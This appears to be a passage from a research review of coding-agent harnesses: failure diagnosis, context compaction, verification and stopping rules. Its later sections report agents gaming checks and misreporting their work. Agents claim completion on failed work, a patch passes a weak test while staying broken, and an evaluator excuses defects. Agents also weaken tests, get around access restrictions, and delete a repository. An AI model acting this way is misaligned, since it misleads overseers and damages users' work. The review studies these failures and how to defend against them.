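| The agent did not check its result properly | 83 |
| It mishandled a failure in a tool or program | 47 |
| It worked on the wrong target or left the wrong final state | 42 |
| It submitted too early or submitted incomplete work | 35 |
| It kept repeating actions without progress | 26 |
| The environment blocked it, for instance through a missing dependency | 24 |

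Clearer error messages could have helped most directly with the 47 mishandled tool failures. In the largest group, there may have been no error message, because the agent never ran the check that would have produced one.

While the agent runs, PROBE records tool results, error messages, the order of events, the state of the environment, what the agent appears to be trying to do, and measures such as how often it retries. From this evidence, PROBE produces a diagnosis that includes the main cause, the agent's mistake, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence. It then turns the diagnosis into instructions for the next attempt, but only if the evidence supports them and the agent can carry them out.

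Each PROBE instruction specifies what to revisit, what to do there, how to verify the result and what the agent must not do. In one cloud case, a service was forwarding traffic to the wrong port, and the agent had submitted its work too soon. A diagnosis alone would identify both problems, but the instructions also specify which signal to check and keep the agent from finishing until it has checked it. PROBE needs no change to the agent's tools or step limit, and a prototype at Microsoft attached it to an existing agent that diagnoses service incidents.

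PROBE's top diagnosis was correct for 168 of the 257 failures (65.4%), compared with 21.8% for the best competing method. The new attempt succeeded in 56 cases (21.8%) with PROBE and in 24 (9.3%) with the best competitor. Some of the 56 would probably have succeeded on a second try without any guidance, so the difference of 32 is a better measure of what PROBE contributed.

At least 112 correct diagnoses did not lead to a successful attempt. A correct diagnosis may not be enough if the agent lacks the knowledge to write the repair or makes another mistake after fixing the first. PROBE also has an advantage that agents often lack in ordinary use, because the benchmark has already established that the first attempt failed.

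## How the harness manages a growing history of attempts

Each failed run adds text to the history: the launch command, the part of the log that the model reads, the files it opens to find the cause, and the edit. Suppose that one such cycle takes ten steps and each step adds 937 tokens, the median that Liu and Han measured in Claude Code. With an opening request of 17,134 tokens, a 128,000-token context window would fill up during the twelfth failed run.

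Agents never refer back to much of the tool output in their history. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, checked which lines of tool output an agent mentioned or used later in an attempt. On average, these lines held 27% of the tokens, and 36% of outputs were never used. The method misses output that influenced the agent without being quoted, such as a passing test, so the share of tokens used is probably higher than 27%.

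The harness nevertheless resends everything at every step. Providers charge only 5 to 10% of the normal input price for text they have recently processed and cached, but this rereading still made up as much as 73% of the cost in the longest sessions. Real sessions are also longer than benchmark attempts. They averaged 99,000 and 140,000 tokens in two public collections, while the benchmark attempts by Park and colleagues averaged 19,000 to 62,000, depending on the benchmark and model.

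### Overflow and distraction

A long history can cause two problems, overflow and distraction. Overflow happens when the history no longer fits into the context window. A harness that can't shorten it has to end the attempt, even if the repair is nearly complete. Distraction happens when the history fits but the model makes worse use of it, for instance by acting on an error message from a version of the code that no longer exists. A larger window postpones overflow but doesn't reduce distraction, and may worsen it by keeping more old text in the context.

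If shortening the history raises the pass rate, either problem could be the reason. To separate them, researchers can count the attempts that overflow the context window, or use a window large enough that none do.

There is little direct evidence that a long history distracts coding agents. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared a full history with one shortened whenever it reached 16,000 tokens, using Terminal-Bench 2.0. With the shortened history, the pass rate rose from 49.8% to 54.3% for GLM 5.1 and from 59.2% to 61.4% for Kimi K2.6, but these gains are not much larger than the variation between repeats. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites gains of up to 46% for small models when distracting text was removed, but those came from office, app and question-answering tasks.

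### Removal, retrieval and summarization

The three main ways harnesses shorten the history are removal, retrieval and summarization. Removal replaces an old tool output with a stub, which is a short marker showing that something was there. This needs no extra model call. Retrieval also stores the removed text and gives the model a tool to bring it back. Summarization uses a model to rewrite the older part of the history as a shorter text. It can condense the model's own messages as well as tool output, but it requires an extra model call and can introduce errors.

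*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex all start summarizing the history when it reaches a set number of tokens. Gemini CLI then asks the model whether the summary has lost anything critical. In Cline, the model can request a summary itself.

The harness by Fan and colleagues can combine all three methods in stages. It keeps the instructions, the task and the most recent steps word for word. The recent steps may take up 30% of the usable window, and at least two of them always stay. The harness shortens only what lies between the task and the recent steps. It starts with removal at 60% of the usable window and adds summarization at 85%.

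Here is an invented example with a usable window of 100,000 tokens.

| Moment | Instructions and task | Old tool output and stubs | Other old text | Recent steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history passes 60,000 tokens | 4,000 | 22,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 62,000 |
| After removal | 4,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 41,000 |
| Much later, the history passes 85,000 tokens | 4,000 | 5,000 | 47,000 | 30,000 | 86,000 |
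| After summarization | 4,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 30,000 | 44,000 |

When the total reaches 62,000 tokens, the harness moves the long old outputs to the store and leaves stubs totaling 1,000 tokens in their place. Whenever the total exceeds 60,000 again, the harness does the same with long outputs that are no longer among the recent steps. The stubs, the short outputs and the model's own messages still accumulate. When the total reaches 86,000, there are no long outputs left to remove, so the model condenses the oldest 45,000 tokens between the task and the recent steps into a 3,000-token summary.

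In the earlier example of the training script, a stub might replace the output that named `part_09.csv`. The agent could search `train.log` again if no later run had overwritten it.

### What shortening adds to the pass rate

Fan and colleagues tested four ways of shortening the history: removal alone, removal with retrieval, summarization alone, and the staged procedure. They compared these with a harness that never shortened the history and ended the attempt when it overflowed. The table shows how many percentage points the methods added to the pass rate, averaged over all four methods and four models.

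| Context window (tokens) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the gain came from avoided overflow. Without shortening, 78.7% of the SWE-bench attempts overflowed at a limit of 32,000 tokens and 8.7% at 128,000, but none did with any of the four methods. At both limits, the gain is smaller than the share of attempts saved from overflow, so these attempts could account for all of it, and there is no evidence in these figures that the model also used a shorter history better. The agents' behavior fits this explanation too, because at the same point in an attempt they divided their steps between searching, editing and testing in much the same way with and without shortening, but could continue for longer with it.

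The largest Nemotron benefited most from shortening the history. With a 32,000-token limit, it passed 6.4% of the SWE-bench tasks without shortening and between 51.4% and 58.4% with it. That is almost as many as the 59.8% it passed with a 128,000-token limit and no shortening.

No method was clearly best on pass rate. The staged procedure was the cheapest of the four in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, because early removal often made a summary unnecessary. However, the researchers list only one input price per model, so their costs apparently leave out the discount for cached text. Editing an old part of the history makes the cache unusable for everything after it, and Nguyen and colleagues put the price of uncached input at five to six times that of cached input. A harness that makes frequent small removals may therefore save less money than one that makes occasional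 large ones.

Adding a retrieval tool to removal made no visible difference to pass rates. Removal with retrieval beat removal alone in 15 of 32 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three, and its pass rate was 0.36 points lower on average. In more than half of the settings that offered the tool, no model called it. The smallest Nemotron used it most, 4.3 times per task on Terminal-Bench with the smallest context window, and passed fewer tasks than without it.

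This seems to conflict with Oin's finding that access to the full log helps with diagnosis. But Oin's model had no other way to see the log, whereas a coding agent can open the file or run the test again.

### Lewis's test with a very small window

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) used an even tighter context limit of 20,480 tokens, which Claude Code's first request would nearly fill. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B worked on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two configurations of one harness, with 480 seconds per attempt. The standard configuration kept the whole history and ended the attempt when the window was full. The modified one started shortening old tool outputs once the window was half full. It left the newest four outputs whole and kept only the beginning and end of the others, with shorter excerpts from older outputs. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72.

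The modified configuration also included a stall detector. If the agent kept repeating a failing command or reading the same material without editing anything, the harness prompted it to try something else. A third set of rules corrected malformed test commands, blocked forbidden commands and cut oversized setup output. Lewis tested these changes only as a package, so the 29 extra solutions can't be attributed to any one of them.

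Indirect evidence suggests that the shortening was the main cause of the gap. It took effect in 140 of the 169 attempts, whereas the detector intervened in only 31. When Lewis repeated the comparison with a window of 262,144 tokens, the standard configuration solved 102 tasks and the modified one 101. The modified configuration still included the detector and the command rules, so if they helped much on their own, some of the gap should have remained. They may still have contributed in the small window, where a loop uses up scarce space and the command rules took effect in 117 attempts.

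With more room, the agents also took more steps. In the small window, they took 6,517 in total with the modified configuration and 3,280 with the standard one, where many attempts ended early. Three other models also solved more tasks with the same changes, including Devstral, which went from 22 to 53. Each model made only one attempt per task in each configuration, so the exact counts would vary if the experiment were repeated.

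The tie in the large window is weak evidence about distraction, because the modified configuration sent only 7.2% fewer tokens per step there, so the model received nearly the same history either way.

### What a summary can lose or invent

Shortening the history requires guessing what the agent will need later. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives an example in which Codex fills its context window soon after a test fails. If Codex drops the test output, it may lose the details of the failure. If it keeps the output but drops a later decision about the repair, it may never make that repair.

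In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such losses on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful attempt after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had one of 12 models summarize the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary with only as many steps as the original attempt had left. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5.

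This test is harsher than ordinary use. In the coding tasks, the history averaged only 2,300 tokens at the earliest stopping point, which left about 230 tokens for the summary. No real harness would summarize so early. A sound continuation may also need a few more steps than the original. The kinds of failure are therefore more informative than the failure rates. When a summary left out completed work or known facts, the agent often repeated the work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent was more likely to stop too early.

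Summaries can also contain claims that nothing in the history supports. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced each of 35 failed attempts to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was following an entry in a summary. No tool output supported 22 of these entries, and three contradicted the output. In the training example, such an entry might be "loading the data is too slow", which the model guessed from the last 200 lines of the log. After summarization, the agent can't tell this guess from an observed fact. The analysis covers only failed attempts, though, so it doesn't show how often agents follow unsupported entries without harm.

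The method by Nguyen and colleagues avoids invented claims because it cuts text instead of rewriting it. It drops older tool outputs of more than 500 characters and cuts the model's earlier reasoning to 300 characters. It also keeps a short form of each tool call, so the agent can repeat the call if it needs the output. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 passed 61.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with this method, compared with 55.5% when the harness summarized the history. In Claude Code, with a limit of about 45,000 tokens, GLM 5.3 Flash passed 76.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with this method and 71.0% with the built-in summaries.

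The researchers' explanation is that the model treats a mostly correct summary as complete, so it doesn't reread the files. It is more likely to reread them when information is visibly missing. This is plausible, but Fan and colleagues found no consistent advantage of removal over summarization, so the result may depend on how good the summaries are.

Each time the method shortens the history, it also discards what remained from the previous shortening. The record of an approach that failed early in a long attempt can therefore disappear completely, and the agent may try that approach again.

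### Whether failed attempts should stay in the history

*Persistent Cross-Attempt State Optimization for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) argues that keeping a record of failures stops agents that write whole repositories over several attempts from exploring the same dead ends again. However, such a record can also lead to more failures, because models tend to imitate what is in their context, even when they can identify it as wrong. Sinha and colleagues found evidence of this in a 2025 experiment, in which earlier wrong answers led to more wrong answers.

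*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in 11 models on math, science, code and puzzle questions. The models were given a wrong solution with instructions to check it, then wrote their own. Accuracy usually dropped by 10 to 20%, and the new solutions resembled the wrong one in structure. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not eliminate the effect. Stronger models lost less accuracy. On one set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1%.

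In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested the effects of the failed solution and the error message separately. They asked two models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For each problem, they took one failed proof and varied how much they told the model about it before it made four new attempts.

| What the model received besides the theorem and a request for a correct proof | Solved by Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
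|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and error message | 40 | 12 |

Both models did worse when shown their own failed proof. Qwen copied that proof in 16.6% of its answers and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When the models were shown a failed proof of a different theorem instead, the copying almost stopped and the loss largely disappeared. Including the error message offset the loss for Qwen but not for DeepSeek-Prover. Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 problems where the failed proof used outdated Lean syntax, so the message identified an error the model could easily fix. No combination of this information clearly beat a fresh attempt without any of it.

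Experiments with code repair show more favorable results for memory. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini at real Python bugs, restored the original code and let the agent try again. It succeeded in 29.8% of cases with no information about the failed attempt, 39.2% with a shortened record of it, and 37.2% with a lesson the model had written from that record. Neither gain over the plain retry was statistically significant. In a follow-up, the success rate was 12.2 percentage points higher with the record than with only a notice that the earlier attempt had failed, a statistically significant difference.

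The record seems to have helped mainly by keeping agents from giving up. Only 13.8% of new attempts with the record ended before the agent had edited any Python file, compared with 30.9% of those without it. But agents that had seen the record broke other tests more often, in 11 of 71 successful repairs compared with 3 of 54. The record raised the repair rate by 9.4 percentage points, or by 5.0 points if only repairs that broke no other tests are counted.

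Shorter warnings might keep the benefit without giving the model material to copy. In *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* (2026), brief warnings distilled from failures raised the average score of two models from 49.8% to 54.4%, a larger gain than warnings combined with a recommended strategy produced. The whole gain came from the weaker model, while the stronger one lost about a point. Distilling failures can also backfire. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 updated a library of strategies after seeing successful and failed attempts. It turned recurring patterns from the failed code into new entries, although the researchers had expected it to delete bad ones.

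The experiments on the two sides partly measure different things. A proof or a math answer depends on nothing outside the prompt, so a failed attempt gives the model little except something to copy. The record of a failed repair also contains facts about the repository, such as which file holds the bug and how the tests fail. It therefore seems best to keep the error messages and a brief note of what the agent tried, and to drop the failed code, though none of these experiments tested this exact approach on a coding agent. The agent would also have to undo the failed code in the files, since cleaning up only the history backfired in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment.

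### Starting again from files

A harness can also end the session and start a new one with an empty history, instead of shortening the existing history. The new session depends on what the old one saved. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes such a harness, modeled on the habits of human engineers, for tasks that take hours or days.

ZenML's *LLMOps database* describes a harness for coding agents that work over many sessions. Earlier agents lost their memory between sessions and left features half finished, repeated work or declared the project complete too soon. In the new harness, a first agent turns the request into a list of features and sets up a git repository and a progress file. In each later session, a coding agent makes a limited amount of progress and leaves the code in working order for the next session.

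In March 2026, Anthropic explained why it had not relied on summaries alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as the context window filled, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Summarizing the history let the same session continue, but the behavior could persist. Restarting with an empty history eliminated it but took extra time and tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this behavior, so the next version of the harness dropped the restarts and used one continuous session with automatic compaction. This is an engineer's account of building a product and includes no controlled comparison.

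Chen and colleagues measured how well an agent can continue from the files alone. In one test on the coding tasks, they stopped the attempt and gave the agent only the files as they stood at that point, without the history or a summary.

| Point at which the attempt stopped | Success from the saved files | Success from the original code | Success from the saved files plus a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
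| 25% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 35.5% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 71.9% | 15.6% | 86.1% |

The saved files helped at every stage, and adding a summary helped further in the later two. But these files came from attempts that later succeeded. Files from a failed attempt may contain the mistake that the new session needs to escape. Version control helps because it lets the agent return to the last commit that worked.

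A progress note saved to a file is another summary by the model and can be just as wrong. Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness*, a vendor's guide based on Anthropic's post, describes information saved in files as lossless, which is true of committed code but not of these notes. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that had failed a visual puzzle wrote an account of the failure and a strategy before they started over. In all 24 accounts, the agent blamed the execution or missing observations. It planned to resume or retest the plan that had just failed in 15 of them, and it did not propose a different plan in any.

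A useful note separates what the agent observed from what it concluded. For the training script, it could record that `part_09.csv` numbers its categories from 1 to 10, which commit corrects this, and that the harness stopped the last run at its 30-minute limit. In a new session, the agent could check each of these facts before the next launch. A note containing only "training still fails, probably slow loading" would lead the agent to investigate the wrong problem.

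## How an agent checks a repair and decides when to stop

A relaunched program may finish without an error and still leave the task unfinished. Four separate things can be true after a repair: the program runs, the tests the agent can see pass, the result meets the requirement, and the agent reports that it is done. In the invented example of the training script, suppose the requirement is to train on all 40 files with correct categories, and the only visible test counts the files the script loaded.

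| What the agent does | Program runs | Visible test passes | Result meets the requirement | Agent reports completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the ninth file | yes | no | no | no |
| Changes every 10 in the ninth file to 9 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Subtracts 1 from every category in the ninth file, then keeps checking until it hits the step limit | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rereads the original script and finds nothing wrong | no | no | no | yes |

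The second repair removes the one number that caused the crash, so the script finishes and the test counts 40 files. But the numbers 1 to 9 in the ninth file are still one too high, so the script trains on wrong labels without an error message.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar failed repair in Django, a Python web framework. An explicit request to flush output, meaning to deliver buffered text immediately, had no effect. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the code so that every write flushed, but left the explicit request broken. The official test still passed because it writes, flushes and writes again, then checks only that some flush happened. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept text but cannot flush, which had worked before. This single case doesn't show how common such repairs are.

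In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied about 6,000 attempts by eight open models at SWE-bench Verified tasks. When the agent had seen the repository's own tests pass on its patch, the patch still failed the hidden tests about 30% of the time.

### What agents report when their work has failed

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the results of hidden tests. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests on one codebase, such as moving an interpreter for the Lua language from one version to the next. Each request, which the paper calls a step and this report calls a stage, starts from the code the agent left after the previous one and has a time limit of two to four hours. Nine models each attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the stages but completed a whole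 task in only 18.5% of its attempts.

Claude Opus 5.5 also labeled a sample of 2,157 final reports, without knowing which model had written them or whether the work had passed.

| Final report | Share of failed stages |
|---|---|
| Claims completion and names no shortcoming | 52% |
| Names failing checks or missing features, but the agent stops anyway | 26% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
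| No final report | 19% |

An agent's report that it had completed a stage was weak evidence that the stage had succeeded. Across all models, 65% of stages failed, as did 57% of those that the agent had reported as complete without reservation. These reports were more informative from some models than from others. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of all its stages and 26% of those it reported as complete, while Grok 4.7 failed 86% and 82%.

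Many of the false reports may have been honest mistakes, unlike the fabricated evidence that Zhao and colleagues found. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, but those tests could miss what the request required, as in Cuadron and Gupta's study. In one stage, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web page layout engine that passed every public test but sized some elements incorrectly. Only two public tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 hidden tests.

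The grading was also strict. About a fifth of the stages asked the agent to speed up existing code, and the agent failed if its version was slower than the reference solution. In 88% of these failures, the code gave correct output, so a report that the code worked would have been partly true.

### Checks before the agent may finish

Harnesses and benchmarks use four main mechanisms to keep bad work from passing as finished, or to end work that is going nowhere.

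| Mechanism | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory check before finishing | Tests the agent never ran, missing files, known failures | A misread requirement, if the agent only repeats its own tests |
| Separate evaluating agent | Cases the first agent didn't think of | Cases neither agent tries, and defects the evaluator excuses |
| Hidden tests | Misreadings, and solutions fitted to the visible tests | Behavior the test authors didn't cover |
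| Cap on repairs, time or tokens | Loops and hopeless attempts | Wrong work finished within the cap |

Hidden tests are rarely available outside benchmarks, because someone has to write them. They also stop being hidden if the harness keeps returning their detailed results to the agent. An independent reference can partly replace them. In a successful attempt at a Multi-step SWE task on the encryption protocol TLS, the agent built a public conformance suite and fixed the bugs it exposed. In a failed attempt, the agent had tested its work against only one existing program.

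A cap, such as Vibepad's limit on repairs, stops an agent based only on how much effort it has made. It can end a sound but slow attempt, though a high cap rarely does.

A compulsory check can be a fixed series of tests, as in Vibepad, or a message that the harness sends back when the agent signals that it is finished. In the simplest version, described in *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026), the harness asks for verification once and accepts the next signal whatever the agent has done in between. A stricter harness in *Beneath the Surface* (2026) warns the agent about missing files or failed checks that it never resolved. Under that harness's instructions, any edit after a passing test invalidates the result, so the agent has to run the test again. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can attach a script that runs whenever the model finishes a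 turn.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organizing such checks, using seven models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified. Eight of the designs reopened the work when the agent tried to finish. Averaged over the models, these eight changed the pass rate by +0.7 to +6.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and −0.5 to +6.2 on SWE-bench Verified. The best one rejected the agent's work while there was still time to repair it. But designs that rejected the work raised costs by roughly 50 to 75%, because the agent often took a dozen or more further steps.

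### LangChain's experiment

*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, February 2026) reports a larger gain for a coding agent from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more of the 89 tasks, with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. Before the improvement, the agent most often failed by writing a solution, rereading its own code, finding it acceptable and stopping.

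The team made several changes:

- Instructions to plan, build, test against the task and then fix any errors
- A reminder, when the agent tried to finish, to check its work against the task
- A map of the folders and installed tools at the start
- Warnings about the remaining time
- A prompt to reconsider the approach after many edits to the same file
- More reasoning during planning and final checks than in between

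LangChain was measuring its own product, and it made all of these changes together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the checks. The team also found the faults by reading attempts at the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

The amount of reasoning may have mattered as much as the checks. When the agent always used the highest reasoning setting, it ran out of time so often that it scored only 53.9%. It scored 63.6% at the next setting down and 66.5% with a mix of settings. If the other changes were already in place for these tests, they helped little until the agent also had time to finish.

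### A second agent as evaluator

Zhang and colleagues tested four other designs in which a second model checked the result. This evaluator started with an empty history, received the task and the changes, and could run its own checks in the same sandbox. It could return its findings to the first agent but couldn't edit the work. On Terminal-Bench, pass rates rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points and costs by 13 to 25%. On SWE-bench Verified, pass rates rose by 3.9 to 6.6 points and costs by at most 4%. These cost increases were much smaller than with rejection, partly because the evaluator was a cheap model.

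In one attempt, an agent translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and the result passed the agent's own tests. The evaluator then tried a subtraction with a negative result. The Python program wrote a minus sign, which the original record format omits. The agent reproduced the error, fixed it and passed.

The evaluator was a fresh reader and, for most of the agents, also a different model, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. Cuadron and Gupta found that reviewing models were right only 53% of the time. A possible explanation for the gains Zhang and colleagues saw despite this is that the agent could test each of the evaluator's findings. A false alarm therefore often wasted only a few steps, while catching a real defect could determine whether the task succeeded.

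Claude Code has a lighter version of this design. The user sets a goal, and after every turn a small, fast model reads the goal and the conversation. According to Anthropic, it then classifies the goal as not yet met, met or impossible. Because it relies on the conversation, it probably misses any defect that the agent's own commands have not revealed.

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a more elaborate system for building whole applications. A planning agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A second agent builds the application one feature at a time, and an evaluating agent clicks through the running program as a user would. Before work on a feature begins, the builder and the evaluator agree in writing on what counts as finished. For one round of work, they listed 27 criteria. If the result falls below the threshold on any of the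 evaluator's grading criteria, the builder gets the work back with detailed feedback.

The evaluator needed considerable tuning. In early trials, it found real defects, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Even so, making a separate evaluator skeptical was easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

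The engineer asked both the full system and a single agent to build a program for making video games. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the games did not respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The engineer made only this one comparison and judged the results personally. The full system also worked from a much longer specification, so the evaluator may account for only part of the improvement.

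With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into features and ran the evaluator only after the builder had finished. The evaluator still found serious gaps in a music program, where the record button didn't record and users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. For parts the new model could build reliably, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense.

### Stopping too early

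An agent that stops too early can fail the whole task. In Multi-step SWE, agents that stopped despite knowing of failing checks or missing features had a median of 66 minutes left. Only 12% of failed stages came within five minutes of the time limit, so raising the limit alone would probably change little. More work may not have made these stages pass. When the same model passed a stage in some attempts and failed it in others, the passing and failing attempts lasted about equally long.

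### Continuing after the work is correct

An agent can also keep working after its code is correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the hidden tests on each version. In successful attempts by the two models they studied most closely, a median of 35 to 60% of the steps came after the first correct version. Agents spent about half or more of these steps on checks. Of the attempts that reached a correct version, 1 to 8% failed because later edits broke it.

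Some of the extra steps are useful, because the agent can't see the hidden tests and needs some evidence of its own. But repeating a test on unchanged code adds little. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such repeats in 50 to 83% of tasks, and they accounted for up to 5.4% of the cost.

Yang and colleagues tested a rule that ends an attempt once the same patch has passed the agent's tests twice. On 386 new attempts by Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, it would have saved 23% of the cost and lowered the pass rate by one percentage point, though the sample was too small to rule out a drop of more than two points. Stopping at the first pass saved slightly more but lowered the pass rate by up to 3.9 points in one set of tasks.

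The effect of such a rule on the pass rate is

−r × u × δ,

where r is the share of attempts that the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch afterwards, and δ is the net benefit of these changes. To calculate δ, Yang and colleagues subtract the share of changes that break a correct patch from the share that repair a wrong one.

With the same model, the rule lowered the pass rate across all recorded attempts by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 points in SWE-agent. The later changes were about equally useful in both (δ was 0.07 and 0.08), but the agent made them in 10% of the stopped attempts in mini-SWE-agent and 40% in SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative, so stopping earlier would have raised the pass rate. A team can measure r and u from ordinary use, but it needs reliable tests to measure δ.

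Asking the agent whether it was ready to submit did not work as a way to decide when to stop. When Yang and colleagues asked after its first passing test, it agreed to submit in only 6 to 7% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, its patch was already correct.

### Continuing when success is out of reach

Some tasks become impossible because of a fault the agent cannot fix, such as a source folder it has no permission to change. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built such faults into repair tasks and tested eight models with a limit of 80 steps. In 98.6% of the attempts that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to recognize that it needed help, on average by step 8. It then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and about a third of the attempts used all 80 steps.

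Agents could already end the attempt and mark their work as unverified. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, and instructions for using it, the share of attempts that ran to the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool also caused agents to stop too early in ten attempts, where they asked for help and submitted no repair although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. A good stopping rule therefore has to include a retry when the fault may be temporary.

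A hopeless attempt is much harder to recognize when nothing blocks the agent. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 147,002 recorded attempts and tried to predict the outcome from the first 20,000 tokens. Its methods could tell hard tasks from easy ones to some extent. But given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, they did no better than chance at picking the successful one.

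Restarting on the basis of these predictions usually did worse than letting the first attempt continue. Under a shared token limit, continuing did better in 216 of the 224 settings tested, because a new attempt had to repeat the exploration with fewer tokens. Shen and colleagues had found that fresh attempts could do better than continuing, but they chose the restart points after running many continuations from each state, which gave them information an agent doesn't have during a run.

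### Repairs that do damage

Some workarounds leave the cause of an error in place and also do damage. Deleting a folder can resolve a conflict inside it, and deleting a strict test makes the remaining tests pass. Both can look like progress to an agent trying to get rid of an error, and deleting the test also removes the evidence that something is wrong.

Pressure to finish seems to make this more likely. In the blocked tasks, Chen and colleagues detected efforts to weaken tests or get around access restrictions only after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. The tool for handing over the problem reduced the share of task attempts with such behavior from 3.9% to 0.7%.

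Checking a repair can also do damage. In one of Zhang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench attempts, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a git server that published what users sent to it. The agent, which had extra instructions to verify its work, deleted the repository to prepare another test, including the script that did the publishing. It tried to rebuild what it had deleted but still failed the task. An attempt without the extra instructions passed, though one pair of attempts doesn't prove that the instructions caused the deletion.

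The deletion happened in a sandbox, an isolated environment created for that attempt, so it harmed nothing outside it. But a sandbox doesn't protect the work inside it, and an agent that maintains a live service eventually needs access to the real system.

Permissions can make some harmful actions impossible. The evaluator in the same study could not modify the work it judged, and Multi-step SWE runs its hidden tests on a copy of the code in a separate container, so the agent can't pass by editing those tests. But strict permissions also create more of the barriers that Chen and colleagues' agents wasted steps on, so they work best when the agent can ask for help.

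Making changes reversible limits the damage from actions that the permissions allow. Git commits cover the code but leave out some files, such as git hooks. The publishing script in the deleted repository was probably a hook, so only a separate copy would have saved it. A harness can require a person's approval before actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message to customers.

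## How much changing the harness changes the results

The harness effect is the difference in outcome when the same model attempts the same tasks in different harnesses. If a model passes 60% of a benchmark's tasks in one harness and 55% in another, the measured effect is five percentage points. Published figures range from less than one point to more than 40, and much of that variation comes from how the studies set up their comparisons.

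### What a fair comparison keeps equal

A fair comparison of harnesses needs the same model, the same tasks, and an equal connection to the benchmark. It also needs a repeat measurement of one model in one harness, with nothing changed.

A fair comparison of harnesses requires more than using the same model name, because a provider can change the version behind the name and a harness can request a different amount of reasoning. Before each phase of the experiment in *Harness or Model?*, Mohsen Arjmandi's software checked which model the provider was serving. Liu and Han set the reasoning effort to high in all three of their harnesses for the two models that offered the setting.

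The software that hands each task to the harness and collects the result is often called an adapter. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the adapter can affect results by running OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 repair tasks in eight programming languages. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch in its final answer, and it passed 19.1% of the tasks. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the benchmark's software generated the patch from them, and it passed 73.4%. A September revision, which averages three measurements, gives 19.3% and 71.2%. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches could not be applied, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. The model and the harness were the same in both conditions, so the gap is not evidence of how good OpenClaw is.

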